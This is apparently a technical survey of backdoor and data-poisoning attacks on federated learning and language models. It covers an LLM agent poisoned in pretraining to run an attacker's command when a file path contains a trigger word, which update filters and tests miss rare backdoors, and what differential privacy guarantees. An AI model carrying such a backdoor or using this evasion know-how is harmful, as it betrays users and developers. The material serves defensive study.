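The two-dimensional example shows how honest training can erase the backdoor. Clean data at (1, 0) exert no pull on the second weight, since that weight is always multiplied by zero. An honest client with a correctly labelled Southwest aircraft has data at (a, b), exactly where the attacker does, and its training pushes the second weight back. If h honest examples call for a shift of 0, m poisoned ones call for a shift of t, and training minimises the squared error over all of them, the compromise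 is

t · m / (m + h).

With equal numbers, the shift is t/2. Whether the label still flips depends on the model's initial confidence in "airplane". The label flips to "truck" if that takes a shift of 0.4t, but not if it takes 0.6t. Because the required shift varies between pictures, the attack success rate over many pictures can decline gradually even though each picture's label flips all at once.

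The attacker's share of the pictures also differs from its share of the influence on training. In the CIFAR-10 version, five honest clients had 20 Southwest pictures each. With ten of 200 clients chosen at random each round, those five would make about 2.5 appearances in ten rounds, bringing some 50 correctly labelled pictures into training. The attacker appeared once in those rounds and brought 100. On this rough count the attacker had twice the exposure, which may be why the attack held up so well. If the pool stayed at 200 pictures when the attacker kept only a tenth, the count would be about 90 correctly labelled pictures to 20 poisoned ones.

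### After the attacker leaves

The attacker kept returning in the main runs, so those runs show that a backdoor can be maintained, not that it lasts without further attacks. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) argues that backdoors in federated learning are usually temporary, because if honest clients also use a weight that the attacker has changed, any later update might overwrite it. The chance that the change has survived therefore shrinks with every round. At a 2% risk per round, for example, it falls to one half after about 34 rounds.

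Zhang and colleagues measured how long backdoors last in a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. A standard backdoor with fairly common trigger words dropped below 50% success 11 rounds after the attacker left, and reached zero after 24. A backdoor confined to weights that honest clients rarely change stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. They describe edge-case attacks as exploiting underrepresented data, and their own attack as exploiting underrepresented parameters. The two seem to overlap, since an input with unusual features relies partly on weights that ordinary inputs seldom use. The overlap is only partial, so training on other aircraft can still disturb a backdoor triggered by Southwest planes.

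More recent attacks last longer. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part in 400 rounds of a defended CIFAR-10 run and then left. Older backdoors declined gradually, while one with a specially optimised trigger stayed highly effective. *STAIN-FL* (2026) adds that a backdoor's success rate can level off above zero, so a rate that has stopped falling doesn't mean the backdoor is gone. Both papers use attacker-designed triggers, which may well outlast natural ones.

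### Persistence and scale in language models

Persistence is harder to achieve in language models, because developers train them further on large amounts of clean data. Souly and colleagues planted their English-to-German backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and then continued training on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell slowly, at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in. With only three cases to compare, they drew no general rule about these differences.

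Clean data mixed in from the start did even less against the backdoor. For an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. This fits the account of honest clients above, because clean examples without the trigger do little to contradict the backdoor, however many there are.

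Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that it can. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained each on clean data to be an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. One of their backdoors makes the agent run an attacker's command when a file path contains the word "anthropic". Such a path can occur naturally but would be rare on most people's computers, so this is close to an edge-case backdoor, although the path might be common on the targeted company's own machines.

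The table gives the share of test requests on which the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Natural file path | Rare string added by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts per request makes the measure generous. If every attempt had the same 8% chance of success, about 93% of requests would succeed at least once. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

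Poisoning barely changed ordinary performance. The four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining with the poison and 58.3% after pretraining without it. On a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never ran the attacker's command.

Neither study suggests that scale alone will protect a model, but they differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents worked about equally well from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, whereas Hu and colleagues found larger models much more vulnerable. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean data and tested for gibberish straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues gave every size the same data and tested a more complex behaviour after post-training.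 Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through the later stages of training.

Post-training does remove some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning gave an attack success rate above 90%. A clean round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated the backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, however, DPO only reduced the attack success rate with the natural file path from 92.0% to 91.3%.

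Both teams used preference data about helpful and harmless answers from the same collection. A likely reason for the different outcomes is that these data cover harmful requests, the subject of the fine-tuning backdoor, but contain little about shell commands, the subject of the agent's backdoor. If so, clean training acts on language models much as honest clients do in federated learning, removing a backdoor mainly when the training examples involve the same behaviour.

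## Why tests and update filters miss rare backdoors

Later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so developers have to find it in the finished model or keep the attacker's updates out during training. Both are harder when the backdoor affects only rare inputs. A tester is unlikely to come across the wrong answers by chance. During training, the server receives only long lists of numbers, and an update that teaches the model something false about one airline can look much like any other update.

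### Testing with random inputs

Let p again be the total probability of the triggering inputs, and suppose a tester draws N inputs at random. Each input misses the triggering region with probability 1 − p, so the chance that they all miss is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

If a fraction p of inputs trigger the backdoor, a test needs about 3/p random inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is then about e⁻³, or 5%. If the trigger is a Southwest aircraft and one picture in 2,000 shows one, that is about 6,000 pictures, fewer than many ordinary test sets contain.

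The tester also has to notice the hit among the model's ordinary mistakes. If the tester looks only at overall accuracy, the drop has to stand out from random variation. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.3/√N, so a drop of p equals two standard errors when

N = (0.6/p)².

| Share of inputs that trigger the backdoor | Inputs for a 95% chance of one hit | Inputs for the accuracy drop to stand out |
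|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (every dog) | About 30 | About 36 |
| 1 in 2,000 | About 6,000 | About 1.4 million |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 360 billion |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that the backdoor always works and that the tester knows exactly how accurate an honest model would have been.

Fifty pictures of Southwest aircraft would be plenty for a tester who already suspected them, since a backdoor with an 80% success rate would make the model label about 40 of them as trucks. But the tester would have to think of the right trigger among countless airlines, costumes and film directors. The counts also hold only if the test set contains triggering inputs, and CIFAR-10's contains none.

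Some tools target the backdoor more directly, either by reconstructing its trigger from the model or by removing parts of the network that ordinary data leave inactive. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) argues that these tools struggle with edge-case attacks, which exploit naturally occurring confusions between classes. Removing inactive parts does seem well suited to a backdoor that uses directions clean data hardly use. However, it requires clean data that represent all the clients, and Wang and colleagues point out that collecting such data raises the privacy concerns that federated learning is meant to avoid.

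### Proposition 1: checking every input

Wang and colleagues also give two theoretical results on why backdoors are hard to detect. The first assumes the tester has an unrealistic advantage, a function g that returns the right answer for every possible input. According to Proposition 1, deciding whether the network f agrees with g everywhere is still NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

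The proof uses one of those problems, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a logical formula made of clauses with three conditions each, such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c).

The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies at least one condition in every clause. The proof turns the formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The network gives each satisfied clause a score of 1 and each failed clause a score of 0. With m clauses, it then outputs

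f = max(0, total score − m + 1).

In the example, making a and c true and b false satisfies both clauses, so the output is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. If c is false instead, the second clause fails and the output is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 create no false solutions, because rounding any input with a positive output gives a solution to the formula.

Let g be zero everywhere. The network f differs from g on some input exactly when the formula has a solution. Anyone who could always check quickly whether f equals g could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

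This result concerns the hardest cases. The network in the proof encodes a 3-SAT logic problem, and the proposition gives no reason to think that a classifier trained on photographs is equally hard to check. Programs routinely solve large 3-SAT problems from engineering but fail on some much smaller ones. The proposition also does not rule out tests that find most backdoors but cannot guarantee finding them all.

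Exact agreement with g is also the wrong thing to check, because a tester can be sure without computing anything that almost any real model differs from g. Even before the attack, the CIFAR-10 model in the Southwest experiment mislabeled more than a fifth of test pictures. The tester needs a way to tell planted errors from ordinary ones, which Proposition 1 doesn't address. The proposition also doesn't depend on how rare the triggering inputs are.

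### Proposition 2: backdoors in tiny regions

Rarity comes in with Proposition 2, which concerns methods that search for a backdoor by following gradients. Take a picture with n pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let x̄ be their average. Wang and colleagues define two very simple networks,

f(x) = max(0, x̄ − 1) and g(x) = max(0, x̄ − ½).

The average can't exceed 1, so f is zero for every picture. g is positive only for pictures lighter than mid-grey, which is where the two functions disagree.

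A gradient-based search starts from a picture and adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the disagreement fastest. Outside the region, both functions are flat at zero, so the search has no direction to follow. It can succeed only if it happens to start inside the region.

The proof then incorrectly bounds the region's probability at e^(−n/2) for uniform data, where each pixel is independently equally likely to be any shade. By symmetry, a random picture is as likely to be lighter than mid-grey as darker, so the region has a probability of one half, however many pixels there are. At least one of ten random pictures would fall in it 99.9% of the time. The probability is therefore not "exponentially low", as stated in the preprint, or "vanishingly small", as stated in the version that Wang and colleagues published at NeurIPS.

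Moving the threshold repairs the argument. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value. For uniform pixels,

Pr[x̄ − ½ ≥ t] ≤ e^(−2nt²).

The original threshold corresponds to t = 0, where the bound is 1 and gives no information. If g instead becomes positive at x̄ = ¾, so that the pixels have to add up to at least 3n/4 instead of n/2, then t = ¼ and the bound is

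e^(−2n/16) = e^(−n/8).

For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, this is e⁻⁹⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The rest of the proof still works. The two functions are flat outside the smaller region, and on an all-white picture f is 0 while g is ¼.

Even the repaired version shows only that such a pair of functions exists. A real classifier isn't flat over nearly all its inputs, so a gradient search would have gradients to follow, though they might not lead to the backdoor. The backdoor in the example is also easy to find by other means, such as testing an all-white picture or reading the weights.

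A bigger problem is that "rare" is defined relative to uniform random pixels, which look like television static. Under that distribution, all recognisable photographs together have a minuscule probability. A photograph of a snowfield could easily have an average brightness above ¾, yet it would count as astronomically rare. Rarity in this sense has little to do with how often people photograph Southwest aircraft. When a reviewer raised concerns about the propositions, the authors replied that Proposition 1 covers non-uniform data, but that result doesn't involve rarity. The sampling calculation is a better guide to real models because it works for any distribution.

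### What update filters measure

Update filters act during training. The server examines the clients' updates before combining them, and shrinks, discards or outvotes any that look unusual.

Norm clipping, the simplest, shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length, so every client still contributes.

Krum assumes that at most f of the n updates in a round are malicious. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, and it keeps only the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals, often n − f of them.

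The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. An extreme update shifts it no more than a moderate one in the same direction. The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately, dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest values that clients sent and averaging the rest.

Suppose five clients train a model with one parameter, and one of them is malicious. The four honest clients send updates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.2.

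| Rule | Combined update if the attacker sends 2.0 | Combined update if the attacker sends 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Clipping at 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Krum, assuming one attacker | 0.2 | 0.2 or 0.3 (tied) |
| Multi-Krum, keeping four | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Geometric median | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one at each end | 0.23 | 0.23 |

All the rules undo most of the damage from a malicious update of 2.0. A malicious update of 0.3 is identical to one from an honest client, so no rule can tell the two apart. In this case, Multi-Krum discards the honest update of 0.1, which is now the furthest from the others, and does worse than the plain average.

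Real updates contain millions of numbers, so the total distance between two updates can hide a large change to one parameter. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, they are 10 apart. Changing one of those parameters by 1, a hundred times the usual difference, increases the distance only to about 10.05. The trimmed mean would drop that value because it processes each parameter separately, but it could miss a change spread thinly over many parameters.

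These rules compare the sizes and positions of updates without running the model on any images, so they cannot distinguish a client model that has learned a new style of handwriting from one that has learned to classify some aircraft as trucks. Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean also require access to individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

### The first tests against edge-case backdoors

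Earlier research found that clipping updates and adding a little noise largely stopped attackers who tried to replace the whole model with one greatly enlarged update. Wang and colleagues tested whether clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median would also stop edge-case backdoors. One attacker took part in every tenth round, as in their experiments without a defence.

Krum blocked plain data poisoning on both images and tweets. Multi-Krum blocked it only on images, because training on the mislabelled pictures moved the attacker's model unusually far from where it started. The poisoned updates for tweets were less extreme, and they passed Multi-Krum. Both filters also rejected honest clients who held Southwest pictures.

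Clipping and the geometric median slowed the backdoor but didn't stop it, because the attacker could insert a small part of it each time and build it up over many rounds. The clipping bound was chosen to preserve ordinary accuracy. A stricter bound weakened the attack, but it also made the model worse and sometimes kept training from converging.

Attackers who could also limit the size of their updates got past all four defences. Krum even helped them, because an attacker whose update it selects supplies the whole of the next model. Under plain averaging, a typical attacker in a round with ten clients has about a tenth of the influence.

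The trimmed mean resisted the Southwest backdoor better than Krum or the geometric median did. The attack took about three times as many rounds, and its success rate had reached only 35% after 1,500 rounds. That delay might be enough if the attacker can't stay for long or the developers stop training early.

The authors don't claim that their attack can beat every defence, but later attacks have gone further. When three of the ten clients in each round were attackers, Neves reached peak success rates of 98% to 100% for the Southwest backdoor under ten defences, including FreqFed and FLShield, which limited some older attacks to about 4% to 6%.

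### A larger comparison

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different numbers of attackers and distribute the data differently. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran many attacks and defences under the same conditions. Attackers controlled 10% of the clients and, for 300 rounds, poisoned those clients' training data whenever the server picked them. The share of poisoned updates was about ten times that in the original Southwest experiment.

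The table gives the average success rate of their edge-case attack over the last 30 of those rounds. FEMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters in which each client is a different writer.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| Norm clipping | 46.8% | 93.8% |
| Geometric median | 54.0% | 96.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 57.3% | 93.0% |
| Krum | 32.5% | 96.5% |
| Robust learning rate | 2.8% | 0.0% |

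Clipping, the geometric median and the trimmed mean gave no protection on either dataset. The trimmed mean's poor result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier threefold delay, since these attackers took part far more often.

Krum was not reliable against the edge-case attack on FEMNIST, although Dao and colleagues call it reliable against repeated attacks of this kind. With Krum, a fixed added pattern succeeded only 0.2% of the time on that dataset, while the edge-case attack succeeded 96.5% of the time, possibly because handwriting varies so much between honest clients that one more client with unusual characters doesn't stand out.

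The robust learning rate was the clear success on FEMNIST. For each parameter, this defence checks how many clients' updates would move it in the same direction, and if too few agree, it reverses the step. That seems well suited to stopping a backdoor that comes from only a few clients. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret. The backdoor's success rate averaged 2.8%, but it reached 100% at some point in the run, and Dao and colleagues list it as staying above 50% for 133 rounds after the attack ended. A low average over 30 rounds evidently doesn't mean that the backdoor is gone.

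They also tested defences that try to identify and remove malicious updates, but only on CIFAR-10. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards the minority groups and then adds noise. It caught 7% of the malicious updates, and the edge-case attack succeeded 58.0% of the time, more often than without a defence. DeepSight, which looks for signs of what data a client trained on, caught 7.7%, and the attack succeeded 49.7% of the time.

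Multi-Krum did much better at detection. It caught 83.5% of the malicious updates, partly because the server knew how many there were in each round. The edge-case attack still succeeded 35.4% of the time according to the results table, though the figure in the accompanying text is below 20%. Multi-Krum caught almost the same share of updates from an attack that used a fixed added pattern, but that attack's success rate fell from 58.2% to 12.2%.

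The few edge-case updates that got through seem to have done more lasting damage, which fits the idea that honest clients rarely correct a rare backdoor. On FEMNIST with no defence, the edge-case backdoor stayed above 50% for 198 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 48 rounds for the fixed pattern.

BackdoorIndicator, the best detector of edge-case updates in the comparison, caught 99.2% of them and brought the attack's success rate down to 24.4%, though about six in seven of the updates it flagged came from honest clients. Some of that 24.4% may be mistakes that an honestly trained model would also make.

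### Newer filters

Distance-based filters work best when honest clients send similar updates. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, reports a traffic-sign test in which the highest attack success rate against Multi-Krum was 6.0% when all clients had similar data and 77.3% when their data differed. The benchmark's attacks use added triggers, but the weakness should also matter for edge-case backdoors, since clients with rare data contribute to the differences between honest updates.

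Several recent defences try to cope with these differences. One of them, *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and Wu, 2026), replaces each suspicious update with a scaled-down update from a similar honest client. Abacha, Teo and Wu report attack success below 2.1% in all their tests. They also report that the method wrongly flags fewer than 10% of honest clients, while the closest competing method wrongly flags 31% to 32%. These results cover backdoor attacks in general, so they don't establish how the method would handle natural rare inputs.

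*TASER* (Huang and Yang, 2026) presents a defence for swarms of drones that train a model together. The defence splits each update into frequencies, keeps the components that matter most for the main task and discards the rest. Huang and Yang argue that an attacker who imitates honest updates ends up concentrating the backdoor in a narrow band of frequencies. They also point out that merely comparing updates by frequency, as FreqFed does, helps little, because the transformation doesn't change the distances between updates.

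Huang and Yang report attack success below 20% for stealthy attacks as a group, with an accuracy loss under 5%. An edge-case backdoor planted by plain data poisoning may behave differently, because that attacker doesn't try to imitate honest updates. If only one input in 2,000 triggered the backdoor, an accuracy loss approaching 5% would also be far greater than the loss from the backdoor itself.

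Obioma and colleagues look at what each client's model does instead of relying only on the size and position of its update. The server runs every submitted model on 64 reference pictures and measures how the internal features vary. In their experiments, models from malicious clients showed less variation than models from honest clients, because training had tied the triggering inputs to a narrow set of features. The reference pictures don't have to resemble the clients' data, but the server must see each client's model.

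With the defence in place, backdoors succeeded only about 1.67% of the time on average when clients had different data. That average combines several attacks, and much of the reasoning behind the method concerns a fixed pattern added to every poisoned picture. Photos of Southwest aircraft vary in angle, background and lighting, so they may leave a fainter trace in the features than a fixed pattern does.

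## What differential privacy guarantees against poisoned data

Differential privacy limits the influence of every unit of data, honest or malicious, so unlike an update filter, it does not have to detect anything odd about an attack to work. However, its definition covers only a change to one unit, and an attacker may control many.

### Group privacy

Suppose an attacker adds k poisoned units to a clean dataset D. Imagine adding them one at a time, so that each new dataset differs from the previous one by a single unit. If training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, each addition can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε. For the fully poisoned dataset D̃, this gives

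Pr[M(D̃) ∈ A] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D) ∈ A].

This property is known as group privacy. If δ is above zero, every addition also contributes a δ, which later additions then multiply. The contributions add up to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), so the full bound, which Jagielski and colleagues state as a lemma, is

Pr[M(D̃) ∈ A] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D) ∈ A] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The first term depends on k and ε only through their product, so ten poisoned units at ε = 0.1 give the same factor as one unit at ε = 1.

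### A floor under the attacker's cost

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derived a limit on poisoning attacks from group privacy. They assign each possible model a cost C, which measures how far it is from what the attacker wants. The attacker knows the training data D and the learning algorithm M, and can change, add or delete up to k records. Because the attacker can't predict the algorithm's random noise, they can only try to lower the average cost over that noise, J(D) = E[C(M(D))].

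If C is never negative and δ = 0, then for every dataset D̃ within k changes of D,

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

The proof is short. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under its tail probabilities, so

J(D) = ∫ Pr[C(M(D)) > a] da, with a running from 0 to infinity.

For any threshold a, the models whose cost exceeds a form a set of outcomes, and differential privacy applies to every such set. If D and D̃ differ by one record, each probability in the integral for J(D) is therefore at most e^ε times its counterpart for D̃. Integrating gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D̃), which is the theorem for k = 1. Repeating this step k times gives the theorem for general k.

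Ma and colleagues also cover attackers who want to maximise something, by treating the attacker's gain as a negative loss. The average gain can then grow by a factor of at most e^(kε).

A corollary gives the minimum number of records an attacker needs. Dividing the cost by τ takes at least

k ≥ (ln τ)/ε

changes. Halving it takes at least seven records at ε = 0.1, but possibly only one at ε = 1. These numbers are necessary, not sufficient, so a real attacker might need far more.

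The result is weaker when δ is above zero. It then also requires a maximum possible cost, C̄, and the floor becomes

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + c) − c, where c = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1).

With δ = 0, the attacker can never reduce a positive cost to zero. With δ above zero, the guaranteed lower bound on the cost reaches zero after a finite number of changes. For ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a cost of 0.99 out of 1 before poisoning, this takes 13 changed records. The difference is small at that point, since the lower bound for 13 records is only about 0.000002 even with δ = 0.

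### The bound applied to a backdoor

Suppose that ε = 1, δ = 0, and training on clean data has a 0.01 probability of producing a model that labels a particular photograph of a Southwest aircraft "truck". If the attacker's loss is 0 when the model answers "truck" and 1 otherwise, the average loss is the probability that the backdoor fails. By the theorem, this probability is at least 0.99 · e^(−k), so the backdoor succeeds with probability at most 1 − 0.99 · e^(−k). Applying group privacy to the models that answer "truck" gives another upper limit on the probability of success, 0.01 · e^k.

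| Poisoned units | Direct limit, 0.01 · e^k | Complementary limit, 1 − 0.99 · e^(−k) | Both limits, applied unit by unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 63.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 86.6% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 95.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% | 54.6% |
| 5 | None (above 100%) | 99.3% | 83.3% |
| 8 | None (above 100%) | 99.97% | 99.2% |

One poisoned unit can raise the backdoor's chance from 1% to at most 2.7%, and four can raise it to at most about 55%. With five units, the direct limit exceeds 100%, so only the complementary limit applies, and it allows a chance of over 99%. The last column gives a somewhat tighter limit by taking the smaller of the two after each added unit. By either calculation, a handful of poisoned units makes a strong guarantee nearly worthless.

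The same limits hold for the average over a set of pictures. If clean models label 1% of the Southwest test pictures as trucks on average, one poisoned unit can raise the expected attack success rate to at most 2.7%.

The choice of ε matters just as much. At ε = 8.9, the value for Google's Spanish keyboard model, one poisoned unit would raise the limit from 1% to 99.99%. A budget that practitioners consider reasonable for privacy can therefore provide almost no guarantee against poisoning. At ε = 0.1, raising the limit to 55% takes 40 units, compared with four at ε = 1.

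### Why rarity opens no gap

The premises behind these limits all hold for rare inputs, so edge-case backdoors cannot get around differential privacy itself.

The definition of differential privacy covers every set of outcomes, including "all models that label this photograph as a truck", regardless of how often people take photographs like it or whether a test set contains any. It also covers every possible unit of data, so the same limit applies to a mislabelled picture of a rare aircraft as to any other picture. Classifying a photograph with a trained model doesn't use the training data again, so the model's guarantee also covers the prediction. This property is known as post-processing.

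The table above would be the same whether an aircraft appears in one photograph in ten or one in a billion. Measured accuracy, by contrast, hardly depends on how a model handles a rare input.

Rare inputs can still have a higher probability of error before any poisoning, since clean models often make more mistakes on them. Differential privacy limits how much poisoning can change that probability, but it doesn't make the clean model correct. If clean training had a 20% chance of producing a model that reads a certain Swedish seven as a "1", a single poisoned unit at ε = 1 could raise that chance to as much as 54%. Private training can also raise the starting probability by increasing errors on rare inputs.

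### How an attacker can exceed the guarantee

The Southwest attacker had 784 mislabelled pictures, so k = 784 under record-level DP. At ε = 1 the multiplying factor is e^784, which is too large for the guarantee to rule anything out. Holding all 784 pictures to the 2.7% limit would require an ε of about 0.0013, and the noise needed to achieve that would probably destroy most of the model's accuracy.

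Under client-level DP, the same 784 pictures on one phone count as one unit. If ε is 1 at that level, the limit is 2.7%, however many poisoned pictures the phone holds. An attacker with ten phones counts as ten units. If ε covers only adding or removing a phone, then taking over a phone that would otherwise have sent honest updates counts as two changes, because it removes an honest phone and adds a poisoned one.

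A client-level ε covers all the rounds in which a client takes part, but it is often calculated on the assumption that the server chooses clients at random. In the main Southwest experiment, an attacker took part in every tenth round, so an ε calculated for random selection wouldn't apply to that attacker.

The guarantee also depends on who adds the noise. A malicious client can't avoid noise that the server adds, but it can leave out noise that it was supposed to add itself, and then the calculated ε no longer applies to the actual training. Weak DP has no meaningful ε to put into the formulas, so they give no guarantee even when all the noise is added.

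### Certificates for individual predictions

The limits so far apply to attacks in general. A certificate applies them to a particular input by proving that no attacker with fewer than K poisoned units could change the prediction for that input. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives such certificates for models trained with differential privacy.

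Their prediction comes from many training runs, not one. Let F₁ be the average confidence in the leading class over those runs, and F₂ the average confidence in the runner-up. With δ = 0, k poisoned clients can divide F₁ by at most e^(kε) and multiply F₂ by at most e^(kε). The leading class stays ahead as long as

e^(−kε) · F₁ > e^(kε) · F₂,

which holds for every k below K = ln(F₁/F₂)/(2ε). With δ included, the formula becomes

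K = (1/2ε) · ln[(F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ)/(F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

In principle, the defender can calculate K from data that may already contain poison. If the prediction stays the same for every dataset within a given number of changes of the observed one, and the unknown clean dataset is within that number, then the clean dataset gives the same prediction.

Xie and colleagues tested this with 200 clients on the task of distinguishing zeros from ones in MNIST. They could certify against at most about four malicious clients, or 2% of the total, at ε ≈ 0.63. Clean accuracy was 97%, on a task that ordinary classifiers perform almost perfectly. Putting their ε and δ (0.0029) into the formula shows how much the result depends on confidence.

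| Average confidence in the leading class | K | Malicious clients certified against |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 | 4 |
| 99% | 3.4 | 3 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.3 | 0 |

Because of δ, the certificate can't be larger than four, even for a perfectly confident model. The reported maximum is the largest certificate for any test picture, and many pictures may have smaller ones.

A smaller ε doesn't always help, because more noise makes the models less confident. The largest certificates came at ε ≈ 0.15 for telling aircraft from birds in CIFAR-10 and at ε ≈ 0.22 for classifying tweets. The certified number of attackers also fell when clients held different kinds of data, as they usually do in federated learning.

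Certification reduces privacy as well as accuracy. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate each average confidence, and every run used the private data again. In a less demanding version on CIFAR-10, they certified against at most four attackers with 80% statistical confidence, at a total privacy loss of 10.15. The small ε in the robustness formula covers only a single run, not the whole process.

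They also compared the two units of protection on MNIST at ε ≈ 0.4. Client-level DP certified against about five clients, holding roughly 1,250 images by the authors' count, while record-level DP certified against about 12 individual images. The comparison is rough, because the record-level experiment had only ten clients, and the figure of five is hard to reconcile with the maximum of about four reported elsewhere in the paper. Still, the gap matters for an attacker with 784 pictures, which is far more than 12 but fewer than 1,250.

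The record-level certificate assumes that attackers change only their data and otherwise run the prescribed training program. Xie and colleagues leave for future work the case where clients skip adding their own noise.

The formula allows a defender to certify a rare input. Edge-case backdoors suit this kind of certificate because the attacker doesn't alter the input when using them. But Xie and colleagues calculated certified accuracy on ordinary test pictures, which is weak evidence about pictures of Southwest aircraft. If a model is only 60% confident about such a picture, the certificate gives no protection, even against one client. The defender also needs an example of the rare input to calculate its certificate and so, like a tester, has to guess the trigger.

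### Certifying training data and test inputs together

An attacker who uses an added trigger changes both the training data and the input that sets off the backdoor. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a certificate that covers both changes at once, for an attacker who can add or remove up to R training examples and alter the test input by up to a fixed distance. The defender trains with DP-SGD, adds random noise to the test input, and takes a vote over many runs.

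Combining the two sources of randomness through a single (ε, δ) pair would lose precision. The method instead uses the whole privacy profile, a curve δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, including negative values. Let p₁ be a lower limit on the leading class's share of the votes and p₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's share. For a given combination of changes, the prediction is safe if

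max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

The left-hand term is the lowest share the leading class could have after an attack. The other term is one minus the highest share the runner-up could reach. The condition must hold for each of the R + 1 ways of dividing R changes into additions and removals.

With ε = 1 per unit, δ = 0 and a vote of 99% to 1%, this more precise condition certifies against three poisoned units, while the formula from Xie and colleagues certifies against two. The figure of three agrees with the backdoor table, where the limit first passes 50% at four units.

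The experiments used a ResNet-18 that had already learned from ImageNet, with a noise level of 3 and groups of 128 pictures. The paper presents certified accuracy as curves, but a Gaussian approximation that it describes as close for these settings gives a rough idea of the sizes. On CIFAR-10, each picture has a 0.256% chance of being in a group, so the noise at each step is equivalent to a standard deviation of 3/0.00256 ≈ 1,172 clipping bounds without random selection. Eight passes through the data take about 3,125 steps. The effect of R changed pictures, measured in standard deviations, is then about

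R · √3,125 / 1,172 ≈ 0.048 · R.

A 99% share of the votes is 2.33 standard deviations above an even split. If all the other votes go to one class, the prediction can withstand about 48 changed pictures with a 99% share, about 26 with a 90% share, and about five with a 60% share, all far fewer than 784.

For comparison, the experiments included Deep Partition Aggregation, which uses no training noise. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. One changed picture affects only one model, so with 100 models, the result of a 99-to-1 vote also stays the same after 48 changes. However, each model trains on only about 500 CIFAR-10 pictures.

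The allowed change to the test input can be very small. One set of MNIST experiments used a distance of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes the input by a distance of 1, so this certificate wouldn't cover a visible sticker. An edge-case backdoor needs no change to the input, so only the training part of the certificate matters for this attack.

Certificates can also contain mistakes. The 2026 work corrects an earlier paper by Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), whose proof allowed r changed examples to shift the sum of the clipped gradients by only one clipping bound in total. Each example can contribute a full bound, so together they can shift the sum by up to r bounds.

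### Protection beyond the guarantee

Attacks can be much less successful than the guarantee permits. Ma and colleagues attacked a private classifier trained on records of 310 orthopaedic patients, trying to make it classify a cluster of ten abnormal cases as normal. At ε = 0.1, changing 100 records could in theory reduce the attacker's loss, which the attack tries to minimise, to about 1/22,000 of its value on clean data. The attack succeeded by their own measure, but the loss stayed well above that bound. They suggest that the bound may be loose because it ignores how the particular learner works, or that a better attack might come closer to it.

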